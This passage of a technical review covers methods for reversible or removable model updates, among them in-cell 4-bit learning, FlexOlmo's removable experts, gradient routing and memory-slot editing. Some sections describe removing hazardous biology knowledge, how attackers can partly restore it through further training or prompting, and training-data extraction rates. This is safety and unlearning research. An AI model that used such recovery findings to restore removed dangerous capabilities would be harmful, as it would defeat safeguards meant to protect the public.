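Here $\Pi_r$ converts the base change to the adapter's rank, and $u$ and $v$ control how much of each part to include. A search tries 20 pairs of values on 512 examples from the task and keeps the pair with the lowest error. The best values of $v$ were usually between 1.4 and 1.9, so the old adapter needed strengthening on the new base. The second step is ordinary adapter training with a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The penalty starts strong so that the adapter reaches acceptable accuracy quickly, then weakens so that it can improve further.

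Xu and colleagues report that ReLoRA reached a target accuracy up to 8.9 times faster than training a new adapter from scratch. That figure comes from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where ReLoRA reached 91% accuracy in 8 hours and training from scratch took 71. It probably overstates the practical saving, because the adapters trained from scratch finished at only 91.6%. The target was therefore close to the best they could do, and a slightly lower one might have produced a much smaller ratio. The paper also gives about 47 hours for the entire from-scratch process on the same task, which is hard to reconcile with the 71 hours it reports for reaching 91%.

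Over all six tasks, ReLoRA took 5,437 minutes, including the search, while training from scratch took 12,628 minutes, 2.3 times as long. Much of the saving came from starting with the old adapter. Attaching it unchanged and then training it in the usual way took 6,671 minutes.

The main experiments may also have been an easier test than real updates would be. Xu and colleagues lacked the hardware to retrain whole models, so they simulated each base update with an adapter of rank 64. A low-rank summary captures such a change much better than it would capture the nearly full-rank deltas Mukherjee and colleagues measured.

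Refitting also complicates rollback. If an operator returns to the old base model after an incident but leaves the refitted adapter attached, they are running a combination that nobody has trained or tested. The operator needs to save each base with its own adapters and restore them together. vLLM can display the name of an adapter's base model, but that field is optional and stays blank if the operator uses the older loading format.

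### Learning inside the rounding interval

Safety reviews and benchmark reports refer to one exact file, and merging an adapter produces another. For models released in a 4-bit format, *In-Cell Learning* presents a different method, which merges an update into the running model so that rounding still recovers the released file.

A 4-bit model stores each weight as a code from 0 to 15. Each code stands for a level, and multiplying that level by a scale shared by a block of weights gives the weight's value. Because there are only 16 codes, a whole interval of values rounds to each one. The researchers call this interval a cell, and they limit each weight's change so that the weight stays in its cell.

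Suppose the storable values near one weight are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the weight is stored as 0.20. Any value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20. The method leaves a safety margin of 1% of that interval at each end, so the weight can move by up to 0.049 in either direction. If training moves it up by 60% of that distance, the running model uses 0.2294, which still rounds to 0.20.

For a whole matrix, the calculation is

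$$W=\hat W+M\odot\tanh\!\left(s\,BA^{\mathsf T}\right)$$

where $\hat W$ holds the released values, $M$ holds the distance each weight may move, and $s$ is a fixed constant. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. $B$ and $A$ are small trained matrices like those in LoRA, with $B$ again starting at zero. The function $\tanh$ turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so no weight can leave its cell however long training continues. It also means that the resulting change is not low-rank. In one test, a product of rank 16 became a change of rank 512, the maximum for that matrix.

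After training, a program rounds every weight in the running model and compares the resulting code with the released one. It has to use the released scales, because calculating new ones could change the codes of weights that never moved. In almost every experiment, including one with 24 billion weights, the check found no mismatches. The exceptions were two long sequences of updates, each ending with one weight out of 1.4 billion outside its cell.

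An earlier attempt with an 8-billion-weight model failed because the researchers had saved the starting values in a 16-bit format. The format was too coarse for some very narrow cells, so rounding gave 37,443 weights the wrong code. Saving the values in a 32-bit format eliminated these errors. Freezing the 0.004% of weights in the narrowest cells, which the researchers could identify before training, also solved the problem.

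The cells had enough room for new facts. After updates, published 4-bit versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models recalled 83% to 99% of a set of real facts, such as recent drug approvals and lottery results. The researchers also compared the method with ordinary LoRA on a small Qwen3 model, using three training runs for each. They measured damage to other abilities by the model's perplexity on passages from LAMBADA, a text-prediction test. Higher perplexity means worse predictions.

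| Update | Facts recalled | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Released 4-bit file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 28.7 | Original |
| LoRA, merged | 90.9% | 35.5 | Changed |
| LoRA, unmerged | 95.5% | 44.1 | Unchanged |
| In-cell | 93.3% | 43.6 | Recoverable after merging |

The differences in recall among the three kinds of update were too small to be conclusive. In-cell learning and unmerged LoRA harmed text prediction about equally, and both preserved the released file. An operator who can be sure of keeping the adapter separate therefore gains little from the in-cell method. The in-cell method's advantage is that the released file remains recoverable even if someone merges the update. Merging the same kind of LoRA adapter changed both scores in the table, so an operator should test a merged model separately.

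The method also increases the memory needed to run the model. The update consists only of differences that 4-bit rounding removes, so the running model needs a more precise format. The researchers ran their updated models with 16-bit or 32-bit weights. At that precision, the largest model's weights take up at least 49 gigabytes, compared with 12 in the released file. The researchers have not yet built a way to serve the update with as little memory as 4-bit weights need.

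*In-Cell Learning* explicitly does not claim that the released model's validation carries over to the updated one. The check shows that the original file is recoverable, but it does not test how the running model behaves. In one failed experiment, the researchers took a LoRA update whose training had gone badly wrong and moved every weight back inside its cell. The model's perplexity on LAMBADA was then about 2.1 million, compared with 24 for the released version.

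Repeated updates can also make a model worse at learning new facts. In the main sequences, each update started from the weights left by the last one, which were often closer to the edge of their cells. An 8-billion-weight model was taught six sets of facts in turn, with earlier material mixed in to limit forgetting. It kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set, but its recall of a newly taught set fell from 76.1% for the first to 37.6% for the last, and from 81.8% to 44.7% in a second run.

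The shrinking room accounts for only part of this decline. When the cells never shrank, the model's ability to learn still fell three-quarters as much. The researchers also restored the room after every second set by rounding the updated weights to new 4-bit codes, which changed about a third of the codes in the 8-billion-weight model. Each rounding creates a new release, so an operator can return to the original only if they kept a copy.

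Starting each update from the last one also makes it hard to remove one from the middle of the sequence, for the same reason that subtracting week two's update fails in a dense model. The paper describes an alternative that gives each update a fixed share of every cell in advance. The sum of the updates then stays within the cell, but each update has less room to learn.

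## Domain experts that can be added and removed

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are separate blocks of weights, and a router selects some of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). If one expert held everything the model had learned from a newspaper's archive, the operator could remove that knowledge by deleting the expert. Ordinary training does not sort knowledge this way, so several research groups have developed training methods that do.

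### Why ordinary experts are not removable

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feedforward part, which processes each position separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feedforward part with several experts. For a token represented by the numbers $x$, the router computes one score per expert and runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores:

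$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{Top}k(W_r x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

$E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the matrix $W_r$ has one row for each expert, and the weights $g_i$ add up to 1. Suppose three experts score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and the layer runs the two with the highest scores. Their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If the operator deletes the top expert, the layer runs the other two with weights of about 0.62 and 0.38. The model still produces an answer, but from a combination of experts it may rarely have used in training.

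In ordinary training, all the experts and the router learn together from all the data, and nothing ties an expert to a subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that the experts a model uses most on hazardous text tend to be general-purpose ones, active on all text. Deleting them would damage everything else the model does. The attention layers, which every expert shares, also store some of what the model learns. Hu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed nearly every expert at every synchronization, which is consistent with learning being spread across the model.

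### Assigning experts to domains

One remedy is to decide in advance which expert learns from which data. *DEMix Layers* (2021) gave each domain of text, such as news or legal writing, its own expert in every layer. Developers could add an expert for a new domain or remove one to restrict an unwanted domain. The method needs labels showing where each document came from, and the attention layers still learn from every domain.

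*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) separated the domains completely by training a whole language model for each one and combining the models' predictions. Removing a domain then means dropping its model from the set. But developers create new models by copying or mixing existing ones and training them further, so later models may retain what a removed model learned. The method also depended on real differences between domains, and performed poorly when the researchers split the data at random. It may therefore work poorly for an operator who wants to give each weekly update its own expert, since this week's data may cover much the same subjects as last week's.

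Running many whole models takes a lot of compute. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) therefore trained separate models, turned their feedforward parts into the experts of a single model, averaged the attention layers, and trained the whole model further. The averaging and the joint training both mix what was learned from different domains, so deleting an expert no longer removes all the influence of its data.

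### How FlexOlmo joins experts trained apart

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) combines experts without training them jointly. The project, led by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is meant for organizations such as hospitals and publishers that want to contribute to a shared model but can't hand over their data.

Every data owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens of public web text. The owner copies the model's feedforward parts, so that each layer has two identical experts, then freezes the original expert and the attention layers and trains the copy on its own data. The copy learns to work with the frozen public expert. Because all the owners train with the same public expert, their own experts also work tolerably well together, even though no owner has seen another's. In a test with four experts,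 a version without this coordinated training averaged 38.8 across the benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for the standard version.

Each owner also trains a row for the router. To get a starting point, a separate model converts 1,000 of the owner's documents into lists of numbers and averages them. The owner then adjusts the row while training the expert, with the public expert's row frozen. To assemble the shared model, a developer puts the experts side by side and stacks the rows:

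$$W_r=\begin{pmatrix}r_{\text{pub}}\\ r_1\\ \vdots\\ r_n\end{pmatrix}$$

This leaves a problem. Training compares each owner's row only with the public row, so a news expert might learn to score highly on anything that doesn't resemble ordinary web text, including mathematics. It would then compete with the mathematics expert for tokens it handles badly. Shi and colleagues restrain each expert with a negative constant $b_i$, so that it outranks the public expert only when

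$$r_i\cdot x+b_i>r_{\text{pub}}\cdot x.$$

If the public expert scores 2.0 and the constant $b_i$ is −0.5, the owner's expert must score more than 2.5 to outrank it. During training, this requirement concentrates the owner's expert on text close to the owner's own data. Leaving out the constant lowered the average score from 46.7 to 45.8.

To remove an owner's contribution, the operator deletes the expert and its router row from every layer. The other weights stay as they are and need no further training.

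### What FlexOlmo gained, and what removal cost

The largest version had one public expert and seven experts trained on simulated closed datasets. It had 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion were active for each token. Shi and colleagues tested it on 31 tasks and report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model. The average scores in their results tables imply smaller gains of 24% in the full test (from 42.4 to 52.4) and 30% in the four-expert test (from 36.9 to 47.8). About half of the gain in the full test came from mathematics and coding, where the public model had scored 8.2 and 1.1.

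Training experts separately seems to reduce capability somewhat. In the four-expert test, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, compared with 47.8 for FlexOlmo, but used twice as much computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3.

Shi and colleagues tested removal by deleting the news expert. The model's score for writing news articles fell, while its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. The result is encouraging, but the test is a limited check of whether the model lost what it had learned from the news data. Another language model graded the articles on journalistic quality, coherence and clarity, not on whether they contained facts from that data. Most of the ability to write in the style of a news report evidently didn't depend on the news expert, because the public model, trained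 on web text from which a classifier had removed news articles, already scored 76.0 on this task, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo model.

### What the opt-out guarantee covers

Shi and colleagues say that deleting an expert guarantees complete removal of its data from the model. This is true of the basic version of FlexOlmo in the sense that no remaining weight was trained on that data. Deleting the news expert therefore leaves exactly the model that the other owners would have assembled if the news publisher had never taken part. Subtracting one week's delta from a densely trained model can't achieve this.

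Experts can only be removed whole. A publisher that wants to withdraw one article must either retrain its expert without that article or withdraw the entire expert. Formally deleting individual training examples requires other methods. The guarantee also doesn't cover information the model learned elsewhere. If a news story appears in both the publisher's archive and the public web text, the model may still be able to recount it after the publisher leaves.

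An optional step called router tuning weakens the guarantee. For each closed dataset, Shi and colleagues trained a small classifier on 250,000 closed documents and 250,000 public ones, then used it to find public documents resembling the closed data. They trained all the router rows together on the documents they found. Router tuning doesn't use the closed text directly, but that text influences which public documents are used. If a publisher later withdraws its data, deleting its row doesn't undo the tuning of the other rows.

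The influence is probably slight, and the operator can remove it by keeping the untuned rows and repeating the tuning without the publisher's selection. The operator could also skip the tuning, since it raised the full-test average only from 51.3 to 52.4.

Deleting an expert also doesn't remove copies that other people have already downloaded. Ai2 published the FlexOlmo weights, so anyone who has them can keep running the news expert after the publisher opts out. They might also recover some of the training text. To test for this, Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and sampled ten continuations of each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

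| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, no mathematics data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Dense model trained on the mathematics data | 1.6% |

They consider these rates an upper bound for their datasets, because the mathematics set was the smallest and the expert was trained on it for three passes. A hospital would still have reason to worry about 0.7% of its patient records. For sensitive data, they recommend differentially private training, which mathematically limits how much any one example can affect the weights. An owner has to train the expert this way before sharing it, because opting out later can't undo a disclosure.

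### The Danish adaptation

Each FlexOlmo expert adds about 4.3 billion weights, so a model with dozens of contributors would be too big for most of them to run. This was an obstacle for Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open language models for Danish and hopes to draw on data that hospitals, universities and public bodies can't share. Ai2, which took no part in the Danish research, describes the project's goal in *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) as a system that lets users download only the languages and subjects they need and run the result on their own hardware.

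Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, shrank the experts by turning them into low-rank adapters. They subtracted the public expert's weights from each domain expert's weights, applied singular value decomposition to the difference, and kept only the strongest $r$ directions:

$$W_i\approx W_{\text{pub}}+B_iA_i$$

With a different rank for each expert, the best model had 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion, and its average score rose from 45.46 to 47.18. The mathematics expert kept a rank of 2,048, while the news expert had a rank of 1. Benchmarks that emphasize reasoning generally needed higher ranks than those that emphasize knowledge.

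The benchmarks covered general knowledge and reasoning, but not news writing or the specialized mathematics and coding tests used for FlexOlmo, so the results do not establish that a rank-1 expert holds nearly everything in a news archive. Cutting an expert down to a few directions brings it closer to the public model, which may have improved the scores by undoing damage outside the expert's domain. Pirchert and colleagues also chose the ranks using some of the benchmarks on which they report the result.

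The researchers haven't yet trained experts on closed Danish data. They compressed six existing FlexOlmo experts, which tests the architecture but not the collaboration it is meant to support. Their design also allows one low-rank expert to use another as its base, although in their experiments they attached every adapter directly to the public expert. If a university built its expert on a hospital's and the hospital then withdrew, the university's expert would no longer work as trained.

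### Steering knowledge into a removable part

FlexOlmo can keep datasets apart because each owner trains separately. A developer who trains one model on mixed data can instead control which weights learn from each example by setting the other weights' gradients to zero for that example. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) used this method to collect chosen knowledge in a designated part of a model, then deleted that part.

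The researchers used gradient routing rather than just filtering out the unwanted data mainly because developers rarely manage to label all of it. In one test, they trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering out the labelled stories did. The likely cause is an effect the researchers call absorption. Once the marked part of the model has learned useful features from labelled stories, the model also uses that part on unlabelled ones, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

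Cloud and colleagues found no such effect when they gave the forest stories a separate expert, as in DEMix. The unlabelled stories trained the general expert. Unless every forest story had a label, deleting the forest expert slightly improved the model's predictions of forest stories.

The separation was less complete in a larger test, on a model with 700 million weights. The researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, including "virus" and "RNA", into the marked part. Deleting that part harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text even more than its predictions of virology text. Brief further training on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage, but the model's predictions of virology text remained worse. So the marked part had collected virology knowledge, but also much that the rest of the model depended on.

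Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter. They trained a 254-million-weight model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feedforward units in each layer for biology. The training rules depended on the label:

| Training text | Weights the model uses | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | All | Biology part only |
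| A tenth of the other articles | All except the biology part | All except the biology part |
| The remaining articles | All | All |

The second rule trains the model to work without the biology part, so that deleting it does less harm. At the same level of general ability, this model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. Training this way was 5% to 6% less efficient.

In a separate test on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part, the remaining model handled Spanish about as well as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish. This percentage fell as models grew, but the largest model in this comparison had only 64 million weights.

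Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules in one model. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment on real data, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. An operator can then switch on different combinations of modules for different users, such as virology for a vaccine laboratory, without training a separate model for each.

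In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a module produced a close approximation of a model trained without that subject's data. Five such versions required one training run instead of five. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

GRAM's modules can be removed, but they are not isolated the way FlexOlmo's are. When the 800-million-weight model trained on virology text, the virology module was always updated, and the shared weights were updated half the time. Training the shared weights this way helps the model use the subject when the module is on, but those weights remain when the module is off. A developer can cite test results as evidence that the capability is gone, but cannot claim that the remaining weights never learned from the data.

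### Moving knowledge out of an existing model

Unlike gradient routing during pretraining, Jin and colleagues' REX method is designed for models already in use. It moves knowledge from a trained model's ordinary experts into new, removable ones. They count how often the router selects each expert on hazardous text and on general text, then copy the experts with the largest difference in each layer. They scale down the originals to weaken them and resume training. Hazardous text now updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the original ones, with the new experts blocked. The hazardous knowledge in the originals fades because training no longer reinforces it.

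Extra penalties during training push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere. The developer then deletes the new experts and their router rows. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and in shared weights that REX never trains, so Jin and colleagues finish by lightly applying RMU. RMU is an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal signals on unwanted text while trying to preserve them on other text.

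Deletion lowered the accuracy of a 35-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 by 48.4 percentage points on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge changed by less than 3 points.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) comes closer to an ordinary post-deployment update, because it routes unwanted behaviour into adapters on a frozen pretrained model. It applies the method to models of up to 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. The programs that flag bad behaviour in its experiments systematically miss some cases, as real monitoring is likely to, so absorption would have to route the missed behaviour into the adapters too.

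### How easily the removed knowledge returns

A model can perform badly on a subject while still retaining most of what it needs to relearn it. Researchers check for this by retraining the model after removal and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns.

| Source | Model | Further training after removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | 0.7 billion weights | 20 steps on two virology texts | Prediction error stayed 0.182 above its original level on virology and 0.032 above it on general text |
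| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights | Equal parts biology and other text | Full recovery took 92 million biology tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU |
| Roland and colleagues | Up to 5 billion weights | 512 passages on the removed subject | Resistance about equal to data filtering and much better than unlearning |
| Jin and colleagues | 35 billion weights | 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning | WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with 44.1% to 78.3% for the best unlearning method |

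In Shilov and colleagues' results, models that had never seen the filtered articles needed 85 to 92 million biology tokens to reach the same level, so deleting the biology part left the model roughly where filtering would have. Wikipedia's biology articles contain about 137 million tokens. Relearning therefore took two-thirds as much text as the original material, while a tenth was enough to reverse the unlearning.

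Roland and colleagues' test simulates an attacker with few resources. They expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover part of the capability even from a model trained on filtered data.

Jin and colleagues tested a different case, in which the developer reattaches the removable experts during later training and deletes them again before release. The experts can then absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the shared weights. The unlearned models in the comparison lacked this advantage. The result is useful to a developer who keeps updating a model and controls the whole process. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if an outsider downloaded the public version, which lacks those experts, and trained it on biology.

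Someone who needs the knowledge for only one task may not have to retrain the model. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like data filtering, to be vulnerable to a user who puts the missing information in the prompt.

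## Memory slots that hold individual facts

Memory tables divide a model's knowledge much more finely than FlexOlmo's experts, which an operator can only remove whole. The largest tables have hundreds of millions of slots, and the model reads only a few of them for each token. An operator could delete a single fact by clearing its slots if no other fact used them, but facts often share slots. The amount of sharing depends on how the model selects slots and how the operator writes to them.

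### How a memory layer finds a slot

A memory layer replaces the feedforward part of a model's layer or works beside it. It contains a table of slots, each with a key, which determines when the model reads the slot, and a value, which is what the model reads. Both are lists of numbers learned in training.

The layer multiplies its input $x$ by a trained matrix to get a query $q$. To score a slot, it multiplies the matching entries of the query and the slot's key and adds up the products. It then takes the $k$ slots with the highest scores and blends their values:

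$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{Top}k(Kq)} s_i\,v_i$$

$K$ holds all the keys, $v_i$ is the value in slot $i$, and the layer calculates the weights $s_i$ from the scores the way a router weights its experts. It then rescales the blended values according to $x$. The layer is much like a mixture-of-experts layer with a million tiny experts.

Comparing the query with a million keys for every token would be slow, so these layers use product keys. The layer stores two lists of 1,000 half-keys and combines every half-key in one list with every half-key in the other, which gives 1,000 × 1,000 keys, one for each slot. It splits the query in half and compares each half with one list, which takes 2,000 short comparisons. A slot's score is the sum of its two half-scores, so the best 32 slots must be combinations of the best 32 half-keys from each list. The layer then only has to check 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations.

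### Training only the slots specific to a fact

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used such a layer to teach a model new facts. Training every slot that the model read while processing the new text still caused forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. The researchers therefore trained only the slots most specific to the current batch of text.

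To find them, they used TF-IDF, a formula from document search that favours words common in one document but rare in others. For slot $i$, the score is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_B(i)+1},$$

where $c(i)$ is the number of times the batch reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches of ordinary web text (1,000 in the main experiments), and $n_B(i)$ is how many of those read the slot at least once.

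Suppose a batch makes 100,000 slot reads, including 400 of slot A and 100 of slot B. Of the background batches, 900 also read A, but only four read B. A scores 0.0004 and B scores 0.0053, over twelve times as high, although the batch read B a quarter as often. Training changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots, though the model still reads the others.

### The test on 1,000 facts

Lin and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced the feedforward part of one middle layer with a million-slot memory. They then taught it 1,000 facts from the TriviaQA question set, one after another. Each training step used paraphrases of a single fact and updated 500 slots. For comparison, they taught the same facts to a standard model trained on the same original data, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, which trains every weight.

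Sparse memory fine-tuning taught a model new facts at least as well as full fine-tuning and LoRA did, and the model forgot less of what it already knew. On NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, F1 scores fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. F1 measures the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the correct one.

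The comparison was fairly careful. Lin and colleagues tried a range of settings for each method and used the training algorithm that suited each one best. The memory model used plain gradient descent, which reduced its forgetting further, and the other methods used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Switching the other methods to plain gradient descent made them forget less but also learn fewer of the new facts. The memory model still forgot least when every method used AdamW.

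When the models learned from Wikipedia passages instead of single facts, full fine-tuning and LoRA learned as much as the memory model but again forgot more.

### What smaller models learned less well

Lin and colleagues built the memory into the model before its original training, but an operator with an existing model has to add one afterwards. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers at three depths to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion weights. They trained these layers on 50,000 general assistant responses so that the model could use them, and then taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

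| Version | Medical exam accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Added memory, KL rule | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| Added memory, TF-IDF rule | 34.6% | 12.77 | 25.5% |
| Memory replacing feedforward parts, KL rule | 35.4% | 16.58 | 17.9% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

The last two columns measure forgetting, and lower perplexity is better. The KL rule, the researchers' alternative to TF-IDF, compares how often the model reads a slot on the batch with how often it reads that slot on general text, rather than with the number of background batches on which it reads the slot at all.

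With added memory and the KL rule, the model forgot almost nothing, but it gained only 2.5 percentage points on the medical exam, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. With the original TF-IDF rule, it gained 0.2 points. Gupta and colleagues report only one setting each for LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a LoRA run with milder settings that also gained 2.5 points would have forgotten as little. The added memory made the model about 10% larger.

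*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, reported mixed results for the KL rule. The rule caused slightly more forgetting than TF-IDF when the model learned from TriviaQA, but made training more stable on another question set. This evidence is weaker because the paper presents its results only as graphs and describes its training data inconsistently.

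### Counting the slots

Low forgetting means that an update did little damage to what the model already knew, but an operator might still be unable to withdraw one new fact later and keep the others. Neither Lin and colleagues nor the two groups that reimplemented their method on Qwen tested this kind of removal.

Undoing the update for one fact is harder if later updates have changed the same slots. Suppose a model learns a thousand facts, one per step, and each step updates 500 slots in a table of a million. The table is large enough to give every fact its own slots and leave half untouched, but the method doesn't reserve slots for a fact. If training chose slots at random, about 39% of the first fact's slots would change again while the model learned the other 999. The real overlap could well be greater, since related facts tend to read the same slots.

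In the Wikipedia test, passages had to share slots. Lin and colleagues used 1,824 passages and updated 10,000 slots for each, so one pass made 18.2 million updates to a million slots. The medical training on Qwen reused slots even more. Each memory layer had 16,384 slots and each step updated 512 of them, so 32 steps could have updated every slot once. Training lasted about 11,250 steps, an average of roughly 350 updates per slot.

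Training also overwrites the values in place, so to reverse an update, an operator would need either a checkpoint or a log of each slot's old value. For the million-slot table, a log of 500 old values, each made up of 1,024 16-bit numbers, takes up only about 1 megabyte. By restoring the logged values in reverse order, the operator could undo the steps exactly. But withdrawing fact 300 alone has the same problem as in a dense model, because restoring a slot it shares with fact 700 damages both facts.

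A fact trained into 500 slots might still be available after losing some of them. Lin and colleagues typically found between 100 and 500 slots that a question and all its training paraphrases had in common, but training far fewer was often enough. For the name of the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp*, the question and paraphrases shared 169 slots, but the model could answer after training only 25. The spare slots would protect facts an operator wants to keep, but they would also make an unwanted fact harder to delete completely.

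In this design, a given piece of text reads the same slots before and after an update, because the keys and the layers before the memory never change. An auditor could therefore list those slots and check which facts had altered them. In the Qwen models with several memory layers, the slots a text reads can change, because a changed value in an early layer alters the queries in later ones.

### Slots addressed by short phrases

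Another kind of memory table selects slots directly from the text. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. At each position, the model takes two overlapping sequences, the last two tokens and the last three, called N-grams. A hash function, which is a fixed calculation, turns each N-gram into a slot number. The model reads that slot and adds its value to the signal passing through the layer.

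There are far more possible N-grams than slots, so many N-grams have to share a slot, which is called a hash collision. Engram treats different forms of the same text, such as "Apple" and "apple", as one token. This reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%, but still leaves nearly 10 billion possible pairs of tokens. To limit the harm from collisions, Engram uses several hash functions, each with its own table, so two phrases that collide in one table will probably not collide in the others.

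A gate also compares what the model has read with the current context and reduces its effect if the two do not match:

$$\text{output}=\alpha\,W_V e,\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

Here $e$ contains the values from all the slots read at that position, $W_V$ is a trained matrix, and $\alpha$ is the gate. For example, the gate can suppress a value for "bank" that fits only finance when the sentence is about rivers.

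The slot numbers depend only on the text, so the system can look up the slots before the model reaches that layer. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in a server's main memory rather than on its graphics processors, and this slowed the model by less than 3%. Because the slot numbers can be computed without running the model, an auditor can use a simple program to list every slot a prompt will read.

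*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the design has since spread to other models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It also notes that switching off Engram's memory hurts factual recall much more than understanding of information in the prompt. That makes the table a natural place to put new facts.

### One user's facts in a shared table

In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) used such a table to give an assistant facts about individual users, such as the name of someone's doctor. Li trained small Engram models with up to 1.22 billion weights. Each fact starts with a trigger, such as "My doctor is", whose last few tokens select about 16 slots. To store the fact, the system calculates values for those slots that make the right answer more likely, and changes nothing else.

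In tests of 16 facts, altering the slots changed the model's internal signals only at the trigger. The other positions in the sentence did not read any of the altered slots, and their signals stayed bit-for-bit identical. Other text that contains the same trigger would still read the altered slots.

Each user's values stay in a separate file, which takes up about 88 kilobytes for 100 facts. When the user sends a request, the server saves the original values of the affected slots, writes in the user's values, runs the model and restores the originals. The operator can remove everything the model learned about one person this way by deleting that person's file.

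Removing one fact from a user's file is harder. If two facts have the same trigger, the later one overwrites the earlier. For more than about 30 facts, Li recommends calculating all the values together, because otherwise the facts interfere when the model uses them at the same time. Deleting one fact would then leave the others with values that were calculated with it included. Even with joint calculation, the share of facts for which the model's first choice was correct fell to between 28% and 35% at 1,000 facts, depending on the model. When Li wrote each fact separately into its own slots, the share stayed at 98% or higher.

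Another limitation is that the slots a model reads depend on the last tokens of the question, so the operator has to write the fact again for every phrasing they expect. With several phrasings of each fact in the table, a small model answered 96.9% of reworded questions correctly, compared with about 75% for the best system that instead searched a collection of stored facts.

### EngramEdit and ENGRAFT

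EngramEdit addresses both paraphrases and shared slots. The model first generates several phrasings of each fact. For each fact, the method finds a change $b$ to what the model reads from memory that would make it give the new answer. It then looks for changes to the slots that add up to the right total for every phrasing of every fact in the batch:

$$\min_U\ \lVert AU-B\rVert^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

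Each row of $A$ records which slots one phrasing reads, and $B$ contains the desired changes. $U$ contains the change $u_j$ to each slot. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for slots that unrelated text is likely to read, such as those for short or common phrases. If one phrasing reads two slots and one has nine times the penalty of the other, the slot with the smaller penalty changes nine times as much.

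Cai and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a benchmark of altered facts. The edited model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of unseen paraphrases. Ordinary training of the slots at the fact's subject did as well on the original prompts but reached only 59.1% on paraphrases. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%.

EngramEdit adds its changes to the table in place, and one change to a slot may serve several facts. An operator can't withdraw a fact by subtracting the changes to all its slots, since that would damage any other facts that share those slots. But the desired change for each fact does not depend on the other facts in its batch, so an operator who saved $A$, $B$ and the old slot values could drop one fact's rows and solve again to get the table that the batch would have produced without that fact. This works only for the latest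 batch, because the method calculates each batch's changes on a model that already contains the earlier batches' changes.

ENGRAFT, an open-source project, uses gradient descent to train slots in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with a limit on how far the model's output probabilities can move. It stores the changes in a removable overlay, separate from the original table. This makes the original model easy to restore, though facts within the overlay could still share slots.

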